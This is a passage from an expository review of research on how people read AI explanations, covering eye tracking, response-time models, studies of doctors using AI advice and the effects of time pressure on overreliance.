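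Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers hid trap sentences among the real ones and replaced the only worker who failed them all. Workers had to find the word and judge its colour to answer, so an eye tracker would presumably have recorded them looking at the right word even when they misjudged its importance. Word length could also confound a gaze study, because people look at long words for longer. Dwell time would then correlate with perceived importance even if looking longer did not affect anyone's judgement.

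Some of the workers may have reasoned sensibly, since someone who rates "terrible" above "the" despite equal colours is using general knowledge about what such models respond to. But an overseer needs the display most when a model relies on something unexpected, and this habit would lead the overseer to miss it. The effect of word length is harder to justify. Schuff and colleagues suspected that long words seem more important because their coloured area is larger, and the effect disappeared when they replaced the colours with bar charts.

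*Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) examines how design choices affect whether people think a saliency map captures a given object in an image.

### Flashing the display for a fraction of a second

People who control their own response time can trade accuracy for speed. Experimenters can prevent this by fixing how long the display stays on the screen and collecting the answer afterwards. If people reach 70% accuracy after seeing one display for 100 milliseconds but need 200 milliseconds with another, they take in the necessary information from the first twice as fast, however long they take to answer. An eye tracker would add little at such short exposures, which leave time for hardly more than one fixation.

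*SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare explanations of an AI that classifies facial expressions. Its program turns a photograph into a sketch of 24 strokes that emphasises features relevant to the AI's label, such as raised eyebrows. In each of 72 trials, people saw a crosshair for a second, random lines for 100 milliseconds, the display, and random lines again. The second set of lines limited how long people could keep processing the display after it disappeared. People then chose one of six expressions and the facial movements they had noticed.

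The main study tested 176 people with exposures of 33 to 167 milliseconds. An earlier pilot with 80 people tested exposures of up to 500 milliseconds and found no significant differences among those of 167 milliseconds or longer. Longer exposures brought people's answers closer to the AI's labels with every display except the saliency map, which did worst. At 33 milliseconds, sketches and simple outlines did better than the original photograph, perhaps because the photograph contained too much detail.

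The comparison put saliency maps at a disadvantage because they appeared without the photograph, and a coloured blob on an empty background gives little information about a face. A version that kept the important parts of the photograph visible did better.

Another limitation is that the experiment measured how quickly people could read the content of a display, not whether they understood the AI. Zhang and colleagues asked participants to name the expression the picture conveyed, and they point out that this differs from predicting what the AI would say. Their program partly optimises each sketch to match the AI's predicted label, so the picture itself contains clues to that label. A person could recognise a happy face in 33 milliseconds without learning why the AI called it happy.

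Speed of that kind matters most when the content is already familiar. Zhang and colleagues did not run a timed test for their other application, skin lesions, because lay people would have needed substantial training to recognise the signs of melanoma. An overseer would need seconds to compare a heatmap with a scan, and probably longer to read an attribution graph. Researchers could fix the viewing time for these tasks too, but people would move their eyes many times during it, so an eye tracker would again help show how they spent the time.

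### Displays of single units and features

A feature visualisation shows what a single unit inside a network responds to. It is a synthetic image optimised to activate that unit as strongly as possible. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether such images help people predict what activates the unit, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Ten people saw either synthetic images or photographs that activated a unit, and chose which of two new photographs would also activate it. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images, 92% with photographs and about half the time when they saw neither. Correct answers came about 3.7 seconds sooner with photographs than with synthetic images. In a second experiment, specialists did no better than lay people.

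*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) used a counterfactual task. People saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different patch covered, and chose the one that would activate a given unit in the network more. Accuracy was 60% without reference images and 66% to 68% with each kind of reference image.

This time, people with reference images were more accurate but slower than people without them. In the 2020 experiment, the more accurate answers had also been faster. The difference makes sense because nine reference images take time to inspect, whereas the 2020 experiment compared two image sets of the same size.

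Good results on clear cases may not extend to ordinary ones. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested 767 units in nine vision models. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time, and the newest models were no easier to interpret than one from almost a decade earlier. But these questions used the photographs that activated each unit most and least. When the researchers chose slightly less extreme photographs, accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic images as references it fell almost to chance.

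Their public dataset contains more than 130,000 responses, each with a response time and a confidence rating. Other researchers can use it to check whether quick answers are more often right. They should include the responses that failed the quality checks, because the main dataset excludes people who were unreasonably fast or slow and is therefore less informative about extreme response times.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, applied a similar test to features inside a small language model. The judge sees five short texts, four of which activate the feature, and has to find the one that doesn't. Across 56 features, human judges were right 65% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Their accuracy was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven. However, the judges were the researchers themselves, so the result may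 not apply to overseers with less experience of such features.

Recognising a feature is also only part of reading an attribution graph. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model sort features into labelled groups, each shown as one node. In a task about capital cities, it recovered a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. Its groups scored as well as those made by people on automated metrics of interpretability. Neither paper tested whether studying a whole graph helps someone predict the model's behaviour. For the graph about Kyoto and the yen, researchers could ask people what the model will answer if "Munich" replaces "Kyoto", but most people would correctly say "euro" even without having seen the graph.

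### Predicting a model from the input alone

The main objection to prediction tests is that they are also only proxies for understanding, as the Munich question illustrates. Capable models are usually right, so people who know the right answer can often predict the output without understanding the model. Someone might score 90% on such questions only because they know about currencies.

The standard reply is to test a control group that sees no explanation and to subtract its score:

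gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

With the covered patches, people who had reference images were right about 67% of the time, where chance was 50%. People without them were right about 60% of the time, so the images account for only about 7 points. Zimmermann and colleagues also found that simple rules that didn't depend on the unit, such as choosing the copy that left the main object visible, reached 63%. These comparisons make the 67% much weaker evidence that the images worked.

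A control group has to receive everything except the explanation. In Qi and colleagues' object-detection study, both groups saw the AI's hits and errors during training. If the study had included only people with saliency maps, their improvement after training would have seemed to come from the maps. Baer and colleagues had no group without heatmaps, so they can't say whether people with badly shifted heatmaps did poorly because the heatmaps were useless or because they drew attention to the wrong place.

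This reply answers much of the objection, but a small gain is still ambiguous. As *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) points out, a small gain can mean that people already predicted well without explanations. If they were right 95% of the time, even a perfectly understood explanation could add no more than 5 percentage points. Test cases in which the model behaves unexpectedly, as the X-ray model does when it relies on a text marker, leave more room for improvement.

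The gain is also an average, whereas checking a gaze measure against understanding requires a score for each person. Testing everyone with and without explanations would provide one, but individual scores are noisy. Someone with a true accuracy of 70% will typically score about 10 points too high or too low on a 20-question test, and the difference between two such tests is typically off by about 14 points. An individual gain of 7 points would be too small to distinguish from that error. Noise in the prediction scores may also partly explain the weak relationship between entropy and learning in the object-detection study, because it would make any real relationship with gaze look weaker.

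## Eye-tracking studies of doctors using AI explanations

Most participants in the experiments so far were students, volunteers or crowdworkers, who often had little information besides the display. Doctors can usually judge a patient from their own knowledge, so they may not need an explanation, and an eye tracker can help show whether they use it. In four recent experiments, researchers tracked the eyes of intensive care doctors, dermatologists, dentists, and a mixed group of doctors and medical students while they worked with AI advice. The participants judged patients or medical images but were not asked to predict what the model would do next, so the results show how gaze relates to doctors' decisions and are only indirect evidence of whether the doctors understood the model.

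### Safe and unsafe advice on a simulated ward

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues put 19 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin patient, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each doctor wore eye-tracking glasses and assessed six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the doctor chose doses of intravenous fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, for the next hour. A large screen then showed the AI's recommended doses, and the doctor could keep or change the prescription. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves. Four of the six were safe, and two were unsafe because they gave far too much or far too little of a drug.

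The screen showed four explanations alongside the recommendation. One listed the five inputs that had supposedly mattered most, and another described in words how much better the AI rated its recommendation than the alternatives. A third gave the predicted effect of dose changes on the patient's short-term risk of death, and the fourth showed the three past cases that had most influenced the AI. The researchers varied the explanations' positions between patients so that none had the advantage of always being at the top left.

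Doctors made an average of 962 fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe, 37% more than the 704 they made when it was safe (p = 0.002). Almost all the extra fixations fell on the recommendation. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 for unsafe advice and 75 for safe advice, which was not a significant difference.

This is weak evidence that doctors ignore explanations when advice looks dangerous. The rise from 75 to 94 is a 25% increase, and Nagendran and colleagues calculated afterwards that they had tested too few doctors to detect a difference reliably. Judging by their reported margins of error, the true change could range from a slight fall to a rise of about 50%.

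The explanations for a given patient were also identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so longer text or brighter colours couldn't have caused a change in gaze. But explanations are supposed to protect against bad advice by exposing the bad reasoning behind it. A doctor who studied these explanations closely could at most notice that nothing in them justified an unsafe dose. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether doctors would look longer at an explanation that was visibly wrong.

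### One experiment in two papers

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, report almost the same fixation counts as the 2024 article, 960 and 700, and call that article a "sister manuscript". They tested 38 doctors, of whom 19 provided usable gaze data, and in both papers 13 of the 19 were men. The 2025 paper is therefore not a replication, and the gaze results should count only once.

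The later paper also reports the decisions of all 38 doctors. The researchers asked them whether they would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Including doctors who asked for a senior colleague's opinion raises the figure for unsafe recommendations to 92%. In one of the two unsafe cases, the "nurse" then made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Only two doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe advice to accepting it.

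Doctors didn't look at the chart or the monitor significantly more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. Festor and colleagues take this to suggest that the doctors did not go back to find out why the advice might be unsafe. But the doctors had just examined the patient and chosen their own doses, and the unsafe doses were deliberately extreme. A doctor who has just prescribed a little noradrenaline can tell from memory that a huge dose is wrong, and an eye tracker does not record that comparison.

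Most of these doctors could evidently judge the case, but they could have rejected the same doses without reading any of the explanations.

### Ratings of usefulness and gaze

After the session, the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at 3.2 on average, on a scale from 0 to 4. These ratings did not correlate with the number of fixations for any of the four types of explanation. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that researchers who rely on self-reports alone miss important aspects of how people use AI.

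This seems right, but the result gives equal reason to doubt the gaze measure. If two measures disagree, either could be wrong, and a doctor may take in a list of five inputs at a glance and find it very useful. The study could also easily have missed a moderate relationship, because with only 19 people a correlation has to reach about 0.46 to be significant.

Doctors found the three past cases the least useful explanation, rating them at only 1.4, significantly below their rating of the explanations in general. Yet the past cases attracted the most gaze for their size. Nagendran and colleagues measured this by dividing each explanation's share of gaze by the share it would have received if people had looked around at random. This ratio was highest for the past cases, at 6.1, and lowest for the list of important inputs, at 3.3. The past cases contained a lot of text, while the important inputs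 were mostly graphical, so the doctors probably looked longer because there was more to read.

Gaze was also a poor guide to how far doctors followed the AI, which the researchers measured as

influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (recommended dose − initial dose)

If a doctor first orders 100 millilitres of fluid an hour, the AI recommends 300 and the doctor settles on 150, the influence is 50 / 200 = 0.25. A value of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it completely. The number of fixations was not clearly related to this measure, whether the advice was safe or unsafe.

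The blink rate, another common indicator of attention, did not either. People usually blink less when they concentrate. Doctors blinked 23.7 times a minute while looking at the AI's recommendation and explanations, and 12.0 times while looking at the chart, monitor and mannequin. By this measure, they concentrated less on the AI than on the patient, even though the AI screen received 6.5 times as much gaze as its size would predict. Gaze and blink rate from the same recording can thus lead to different conclusions about how seriously doctors took the AI.

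### Dermatologists who disagreed with the AI

A biopsy can settle whether a mole is cancerous, whereas there is no agreed correct dose for a patient with sepsis. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 magnified photographs each, half of melanomas and half of harmless moles. In the first phase, the dermatologists saw the AI's diagnosis next to each image. In the second, they also saw an explanation that named the visual signs the AI had detected and outlined where they were.

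The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles that a doctor diagnoses correctly. It rose from 79.9% without explanations to 82.7% with them (p = 0.013). With eight images of each kind, one more correct diagnosis raises a doctor's score by 6.25 points, so the average gain was less than half a correct diagnosis per doctor. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

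The explanations may not have caused the improvement, because everyone saw them in the second phase, on the same images in the same order. The phases were at least two weeks apart, and Chanda and colleagues did not tell the dermatologists that the images would be the same. They also cite research showing that doctors have a limited ability to recognise medical images they have seen before. All this makes it less likely that the dermatologists remembered individual moles, but they may still have become better at the task or more used to the AI. A comparison group that saw only the AI's diagnosis in both phases would have shown how much people improve without explanations.

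Dermatologists made more fixations when their diagnosis differed from the AI's. Without explanations, they averaged 19.6 fixations when they disagreed with the AI and 14.2 when they agreed. With explanations, the averages were 22.7 and 16.7. Chanda and colleagues suggest that doctors examine a case more thoroughly when they disagree with the AI, perhaps returning to details or searching for inconsistencies.

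If so, a high fixation count could indicate independent checking. But a hard image could also cause both the extra fixations and the disagreement. The researchers measured difficulty by how evenly the dermatologists' diagnoses were split. In the phase without explanations, harder images received slightly more fixations, with a correlation of 0.14. Experience may matter too, because less experienced dermatologists made more fixations and may also have disagreed with the AI more often. The comparison pooled cases from different doctors, so it can't distinguish doctors who look longer when they disagree from doctors who always look longer. Comparing each doctor's fixations when agreeing and disagreeing with the AI on equally hard images would come closer to isolating the effect of disagreement.

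Disagreeing with the AI is also useful only if the AI is wrong. Chanda and colleagues analysed the cases with incorrect AI diagnoses separately and found no significant difference between the phases with and without explanations.

### Webcams and dedicated trackers

Of the 76 dermatologists, 51 took part online, and software estimated their gaze from webcam video. The other 25 came to a test site and wore an eye-tracking headset. The table shows the average number of fixations per case.

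| Phase | Doctor and AI | Webcam | Dedicated tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | Agreed | 8.2 | 19.4 |
| Diagnosis only | Disagreed | 13.4 | 24.9 |
| With explanation | Agreed | 9.8 | 22.6 |
| With explanation | Disagreed | 17.1 | 28.7 |

Both methods recorded about five to seven more fixations when doctor and AI disagreed. Because the webcam counts were much lower, this was an increase of 63% to 74% by webcam but only 27% to 28% with the headset. A threshold set with one method would fail with the other. For example, a hospital might use headset data to decide that fewer than 15 fixations meant a careless reading. By webcam, doctors averaged only 13.4 fixations even when they overruled the AI's diagnosis, so the average such reading would count as careless.

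The webcams probably missed or merged many fixations, but the equipment may not explain the whole gap. The two methods were used by different doctors in different surroundings, and the doctors with headsets were more accurate even without explanations (84.0% versus 77.8%). Recording the same people with both devices at once would show how much of the gap comes from the equipment.

Webcams also lose more data. With 16 images each, the 51 online participants should have produced 816 cases per phase, but the gaze analysis includes only 353. It includes all 400 cases from the 25 people with headsets. Webcams make it cheap to recruit doctors who can't visit a laboratory, but losing more than half of the cases offsets some of that advantage.

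Pooling webcam and headset data can hide a relationship between fixations and difficulty. In the phase with explanations, the correlation was 0.13 for each device but 0.01 for the combined data. This can happen if the group with far more fixations also saw cases that scored as easier, because the difference between the groups then offsets the positive trend within each group.

Measurements may not be comparable even between studies that use the same equipment. The intensive care doctors wore the same type of headset as the 25 dermatologists, but their average fixation on the mannequin lasted 135 milliseconds, compared with an average of 309 in the dermatology study. The tasks differed, since one group walked round a ward and the other studied photographs, but software settings could also contribute to a gap this large.

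### A card that sent people back to the X-ray

Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, tested a display meant to make people check the AI's advice. They showed 56 clinically trained people 24 chest X-rays each and asked whether there was fluid around the lungs. Each X-ray came with an AI recommendation, which the researchers had again prepared themselves. The recommendation was right for 18 X-rays and wrong for six. Half the participants could open a card that named a region to inspect and the signs to look for there, such as a blunted corner where the diaphragm meets the ribs.

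The table shows the results for the six X-rays with wrong advice.

| Measure | Without card | With card |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze transitions between AI output and X-ray | 6.04 | 8.52 |
| Transitions per second | 0.91 | 1.09 |
| Dwell time on the X-ray | 4.26 s | 5.12 s |
| Wrong advice correctly rejected | 51.2% | 56.5% |

People with the card moved their gaze between the AI's answer and the X-ray 41% more often, and looked at the X-ray for 20% longer. Both effects were larger when the advice was wrong. People with the card also took longer overall, and the share of that time they spent on the X-ray did not change significantly, so dwell time alone would exaggerate how much their priorities had shifted. Their rate of transitions was also higher, which suggests that the extra time was not the only reason for the extra transitions, but the evidence for this is thin (p = 0.049).

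The additional checking made little difference to the answers. Each group made about 168 decisions on X-rays with wrong advice, so the rise from 51.2% to 56.5% is about nine more correct rejections. Han and colleagues report the rise only descriptively, not as evidence of better diagnosis. Guessing would have produced about 50% on this yes-or-no question. Many participants apparently looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray several times and still couldn't tell that the advice was wrong. Some of the supposed errors may have been debatable, because the researchers took the correct answers from a public dataset's labels instead of obtaining new diagnoses.

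All participants saw the wrong advice on the same six X-rays. If people looked longer at these than at the other 18, the six images could simply have been more ambiguous, and the researchers' rough adjustment for difficulty can't rule that out. The comparison between people with and without the card is safer, since both groups saw the same six.

The researchers also recorded whether people did anything to check the advice, such as zooming in. People accepted wrong advice without any such action in 37.5% of trials when they had no card and 31.0% when they had one. But opening the card counted as a check, so the group with the card had an extra way to be recorded as checking. Han and colleagues therefore treat these figures as exploratory.

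They call the card a "verifiable explanation", but it contained no heatmap or confidence score. It resembled a short checklist for finding fluid, which someone could follow perfectly without learning what the model had responded to. A saliency map might have a different effect, because it also adds something to the image that people have to interpret. In the chocolate experiments, a misplaced box made people search less of the image.

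Han and colleagues caution that the transitions and dwell time in their gaze data do not directly demonstrate comprehension, and that frequent switching may also come from uncertainty, a difficult case or a demanding interface.

Castner, Arsiwala-Scheppach and colleagues (2024) interpret the same kind of eye movement much less favourably in *Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems*. Dentists looked for tooth decay on X-rays, with or without an AI that they could switch on and off. With the AI available, their gaze moved 912 times in total from the AI's list of findings to the X-ray, compared with 131 times from the same area of the screen without it. Median viewing time for the parts of the screen around the X-ray rose from 2.3 to 5.5 seconds, while the number of fixations on the X-ray itself did not change significantly. Castner and colleagues worry that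 such movements interrupt a fast and well-practised search.

Counting transitions cannot show whether each one is a check or an interruption, because that depends on what the person does with it. Timing may help a little. The dentists first switched the AI on after an average of 44% of the viewing time, and kept it on for about a quarter of the total. Someone who has already inspected most of the X-ray before moving between it and the list is more likely to be comparing the AI's findings with their own opinion.

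### Experienced doctors look differently

In the dermatology study, the more experienced of the 23 dermatologists with headsets made fewer fixations. The correlation between experience and fixations was −0.78 when they saw only the AI's diagnosis and −0.61 when they also saw the explanation. The webcam data showed no significant correlation. Across both groups, experience was unrelated to how much a dermatologist's accuracy rose in the phase with explanations (correlation of −0.08).

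Experts do not always make fewer fixations. Gegenfurtner, Lehtinen and Säljö (2011), in *Expertise Differences in the Comprehension of Visualizations*, combined 65 publications that compared the eye movements of 819 experts, 187 intermediates and 893 novices. They expressed each difference as a correlation between −1 and 1, with positive values meaning that experts scored higher on the measure.

| Measure | Experts compared with novices |
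|---|---|
| Fixations in total | −0.04 |
| Fixations on relevant areas | 0.53 |
| Fixations on irrelevant areas | −0.31 |
| Duration of each fixation | −0.09 |
| Time until first fixation on a relevant area | −0.31 |
| Response time | −0.38 |
| Accuracy | 0.45 |

On average, experts and novices hardly differed in their total number of fixations, but experts directed more of them at relevant areas. The three figures for relevant or irrelevant areas are less certain than the other four, because they come from only three to eight data sets each, while the others each come from at least 37. The studies also varied widely. The standard deviation for total fixations was 0.41, so experts made clearly fewer fixations than novices in some studies and clearly more in others.

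Gegenfurtner and colleagues relate these results to three theories of expertise. According to the information-reduction hypothesis, people learn with practice which parts of a picture they can ignore. In the holistic model of image perception, experts take in more of a picture at once, including parts they are not looking at directly, and so find the important places sooner. Under the theory of long-term working memory, experts store and retrieve familiar material faster, which should shorten their fixations. The theories are compatible, and the results agree with each to some extent.

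These findings explain why a norm based on novices would misjudge experts. Suppose a hospital finds that medical students who read X-rays correctly with heatmaps usually make at least 20 fixations, so it flags any reading with fewer as careless. It would flag a consultant who goes straight to a suspicious shadow, examines it with six fixations and compares it with the other lung in four more, even though the consultant inspected everything that mattered. If the hospital instead took few fixations as a sign that the heatmap was easy to understand, it would conclude that the consultant had understood a heatmap they had barely looked at.

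Counting fixations on relevant areas would be better, but researchers would first have to decide whether the heatmap is relevant. The heatmap matters for judging the model, but a consultant who can diagnose the patient from the scan alone may ignore it. The selectivity that makes experts fast could therefore keep them from looking at the explanation, much as it may have kept radiologists from noticing the gorilla on the lung scans.

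A norm based on experts would also have to come from the same task. *Eye-tracking biomarkers of clinical expertise in ECG interpretation* (2026) reports that experts made fewer fixations than novices within each diagnostic area of a heart trace, but more on the trace as a whole, because they looked at more of the relevant areas. In *Eye tracking reveals expert gaze patterns during intracytoplasmic sperm injection* (2026), a study of a fertility procedure, experts made fewer but longer fixations than novices (578 milliseconds on average against 510). The meta-analysis had found slightly shorter fixations for experts. Of its 73 data sets, 41 came from sport and only 11 from medicine, and the differences depended on the display. Experts tended to make fewer fixations than novices on still pictures (−0.22) but not on moving ones (0.05). *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 1* (2024) cites a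 later review, which also found that the best explanation of expert performance depends on the task.

Differences in experience could also have affected the studies of AI advice. In the X-ray experiment, 15 of the 28 people with the card were medical students, compared with 11 of the 28 without it. If less experienced people move their gaze more, as the less experienced dermatologists did, this imbalance may account for some of the extra transitions. Han and colleagues did not include training level in their main statistical models.

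In the intensive care experiment, the eye-tracking equipment lost data mostly from senior doctors. Festor and colleagues report that 55% of the 38 doctors were senior, but only 6 of the 19 with gaze data were. About 15 of the 21 senior doctors must have dropped out of the gaze analysis, compared with 4 of the 17 junior ones. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, although Festor and colleagues say there was no evidence of bias from the lost data. The averages of 962 and 704 fixations mostly describe junior doctors, who also asked for a second opinion much more often than senior ones (70% against 28%).

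### Experience of medicine and experience of AI

A senior radiologist may have less experience with saliency maps than a junior colleague. The studies of doctors cannot show how experience with AI changes gaze, but an experiment on news readers gives some indication. In *More Human or More AI?*, Kusters, Prajod and colleagues (2026) showed 32 people news articles with displays of how journalists and AI had divided the work. The displays were a short text, a chatbot with set questions, and two timelines, one organised by task and the other by who did what. The researchers excluded poor recordings, which left gaze data from 20 people.

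People who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly looked at the displays for longer and made more fixations. People with more experience of using ChatGPT looked for less time and made shorter fixations. The analysis included both characteristics, so the result for each accounts for the other. Kusters and colleagues suggest that people with more ChatGPT experience need less time to process the information. They may also have been less curious about it. People who rated their AI knowledge more highly may have looked longer because they saw more in the display worth checking, though the gaze data can't confirm this.

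These relationships are tentative because they come from 20 people who rated their own knowledge, and reading about a news article is very different from treating a patient. The results still suggest that "experienced with AI" is too broad a category. Being familiar with a tool and knowing how such tools work could have opposite effects on how long an overseer looks at an explanation, and years of medical practice could add a third effect. If a consultant and a junior doctor look at a heatmap for the same two seconds, the consultant may have dismissed it as irrelevant to the diagnosis, while the junior doctor may have recognised a familiar pattern.

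In the same experiment, gaze, ratings and understanding did not match. The timeline showing who did what drew the longest average fixations of the four displays, which is usually interpreted as a sign of difficulty. Yet people rated it clearer and easier to understand than the text or the chatbot. When journalists had done most of the work, it also misled people more than the other displays did, leading them to attribute more of the article to AI. Kusters and colleagues could detect this because they knew how each article had been produced and asked readers who had done what.

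## Time pressure and reading times from logs

A radiologist who looks at a heatmap for only two seconds may be in a hurry. People with a deadline answer on less evidence than they would like, so their response times fall even when a display is hard to read. The inspectors in the chocolate task had five seconds per photograph in both blocks, with and without highlights. The limit therefore can't explain the differences between the blocks, but it makes the inspectors' times hard to compare with those from a study without a time limit.

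### Separating haste from difficulty

Psychologists use the diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff developed, to distinguish hasty answers from easy ones. It treats a choice between two answers as a gradual accumulation of evidence. The evidence X starts between two boundaries, one at 0 and one at a, and the person answers as soon as it reaches either. *Divide-and-Conquer* (2026) writes the change in X over a short time dt as

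dX = v dt + σ dW

where v is the drift, the average rate at which evidence accumulates, and σ dW is random noise. Because of the noise, people sometimes reach the wrong boundary even when the evidence favours the right answer.

The distance a between the boundaries represents caution, because a wider gap takes more evidence to cross. The drift v represents the quality of the evidence a person gets from the display. The rest of the response time is a fixed non-decision time for taking in the display and pressing the button. According to *Motivation by reward jointly improves speed and accuracy*, instructions to be fast or accurate can change a, while the difficulty of the task can change v. A deadline should therefore mainly lower a.

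Suppose one boundary stands for the right answer and the other for the wrong one, the evidence starts halfway between them, and σ is 1. Then

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−av))

mean decision time = (a / 2v) × tanh(av / 2)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. Both formulas come from *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025), which uses a for half the distance between the boundaries. The table applies them to a careful and a hasty reader, each with an easy and a hard display.

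| Reader | Display | a | v | Correct | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Easy | 2 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 s |
| Careful | Hard | 2 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 s |
| Hasty | Easy | 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.23 s |
| Hasty | Hard | 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.24 s |

The careful reader of the hard display and the hasty reader of the easy one both get 73% right, but the careful reader takes four times as long. A designer should improve the display for the careful reader, while the hasty reader needs more time.

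Haste also distorts comparisons between displays. The careful reader takes 0.16 seconds longer on the hard display than on the easier one, but the hasty reader takes only about 0.01 seconds longer, although the display is equally hard for both. The difference in accuracy shrinks much less, from 15 to 11 percentage points, so a study with a deadline should compare errors as well as times.

Researchers have to infer a and v from the readers' answers. An accuracy of 73% implies that av is about 1, which fits both readers. The spread of their response times distinguishes them, with a standard deviation of 0.19 seconds for the hasty reader of the easy display and 0.74 seconds for the careful reader of the hard one. The spread is useful because it isn't affected by a fixed non-decision time, which lengthens every response equally. A simplified version of the model, EZ-diffusion, needs only the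 accuracy and the mean and variance of the response times on correct answers.

A low drift may reflect a less sensitive overseer rather than a bad display. *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* describes drift as depending on both the strength of the stimulus and the sensitivity of the perceiver. People also differ in how cautious they are when there is no deadline, which *Paper-Based Assessment of the Effects of Aging on Response Time* treats as a matter of response style. An overseer who expects the AI to be right may also start closer to the "accept" boundary. That person will accept quickly even if the display is unclear, and the two formulas above no longer apply.

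### Why the model suits glances better than long reading

*Performance-contingent reward increases the use of congruent distracting information* notes that researchers typically apply the diffusion model to very fast choices between two options, but it cites one application to a task that took several seconds per trial. Accepting or rejecting a finding after a glance at a heatmap may be close enough to a very fast two-option choice for the model to apply.

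Someone reading an attribution graph looks for labels, follows arrows and goes back to check, so evidence arrives in jumps rather than at a steady rate. Search time also varies between graphs, so non-decision time is no longer fixed. If the reader follows the wrong arrow early on, everything after it may support the wrong answer, and more caution won't help. Fitting the model to a minute of such reading would still produce values for a and v, but they would be hard to interpret.

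### Reading and deciding against the clock

Time limits also change eye movements. In *Hierarchical Resource Rationality Explains Human Reading Behavior*, Bai, Jin and colleagues (2026) tracked the gaze of 39 people who read short texts with limits of 30, 60 or 90 seconds. With 30 seconds instead of 90, readers skipped more words (39% against 31%) and returned to earlier words less often (a rate of 0.32 against 0.59). They also answered fewer multiple-choice questions correctly (59% against 83%).

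People with less time understood less and had no time to go back to earlier words, so their fewer returns do not suggest that the text was easy, as fewer returns usually would. They read only slightly faster, at 192 words a minute instead of 166. At those speeds, people could read about 96 words in 30 seconds and about 249 in 90 seconds, so some of the wrong answers may concern passages that they never reached. Bai and colleagues also cite a French study in which average fixations were shorter under more time pressure, which makes fixation durations from a quiet laboratory a poor standard for a busy ward.

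These were plain texts. Experiments on AI advice under time limits have mostly measured whether people followed the advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone and repeated the task two weeks later with a real AI system. The system displayed its own estimate, the cells it had detected and an explanation based on typical examples. In both rounds, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance on the AI with a variant of the influence formula from the intensive care study:

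reliance = |final − initial| / (|final − AI| + |final − initial|)

Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017).

Unlike the doctors' formula, this one ignores the direction of a change. If the AI's estimate is 40%, an expert who moves towards it from 20% to 30% has a reliance of 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5, but one who moves away from it, from 20% to 10%, still has a reliance of 10 / (30 + 10) = 0.25. Estimates made two weeks apart will differ even if people ignore the AI, and probably by more when they have only ten seconds, so part of the small increase could be noise.

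In about 7% of their estimates with the AI, experts replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one after seeing wrong advice. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, a threshold for genetic testing. The rate was the same with and without the countdown, but these wrong estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, based on only 19 cases each. Under time pressure, experts had an average error of 12.2 points with the AI and 15.3 without it, so relying on it was not unreasonable overall.

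The countdown had a larger effect on laypeople solving puzzles. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked 316 people to choose medicines for imaginary aliens using a set of rules. Some saw the AI's recommendation and a short explanation with the puzzle, and others saw them only after giving a first answer. People under time pressure had a 60-second timer for each puzzle, which turned red at zero but did not stop them. The best medicine scored 1, a correct but inferior one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The table gives averages without and with the timer.

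| AI advice | Time per puzzle | Poor advice followed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 → 44 s | – | 0.66 → 0.51 |
| With the puzzle | 76 → 41 s | 41% → 59% | 0.77 → 0.74 |
| After a first answer | 79 → 55 s | 36% → 44% | 0.79 → 0.76 |

With the timer running, people who saw the advice together with the puzzle were 14 seconds faster than those who saw it afterwards and scored about the same, but they accepted 59% of the wrong or inferior recommendations. This hardly lowered their average score because the AI's own average was 0.70, so people could do fairly well just by copying it. A hospital that tracked only speed and overall accuracy would miss the increase in overreliance until the AI got worse.

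In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. They kept answering quickly in the untimed blocks that followed timed ones. An overseer used to a crowded schedule might also rush through a laboratory study with no time limit, so removing the deadline may not be enough to restore careful reading.

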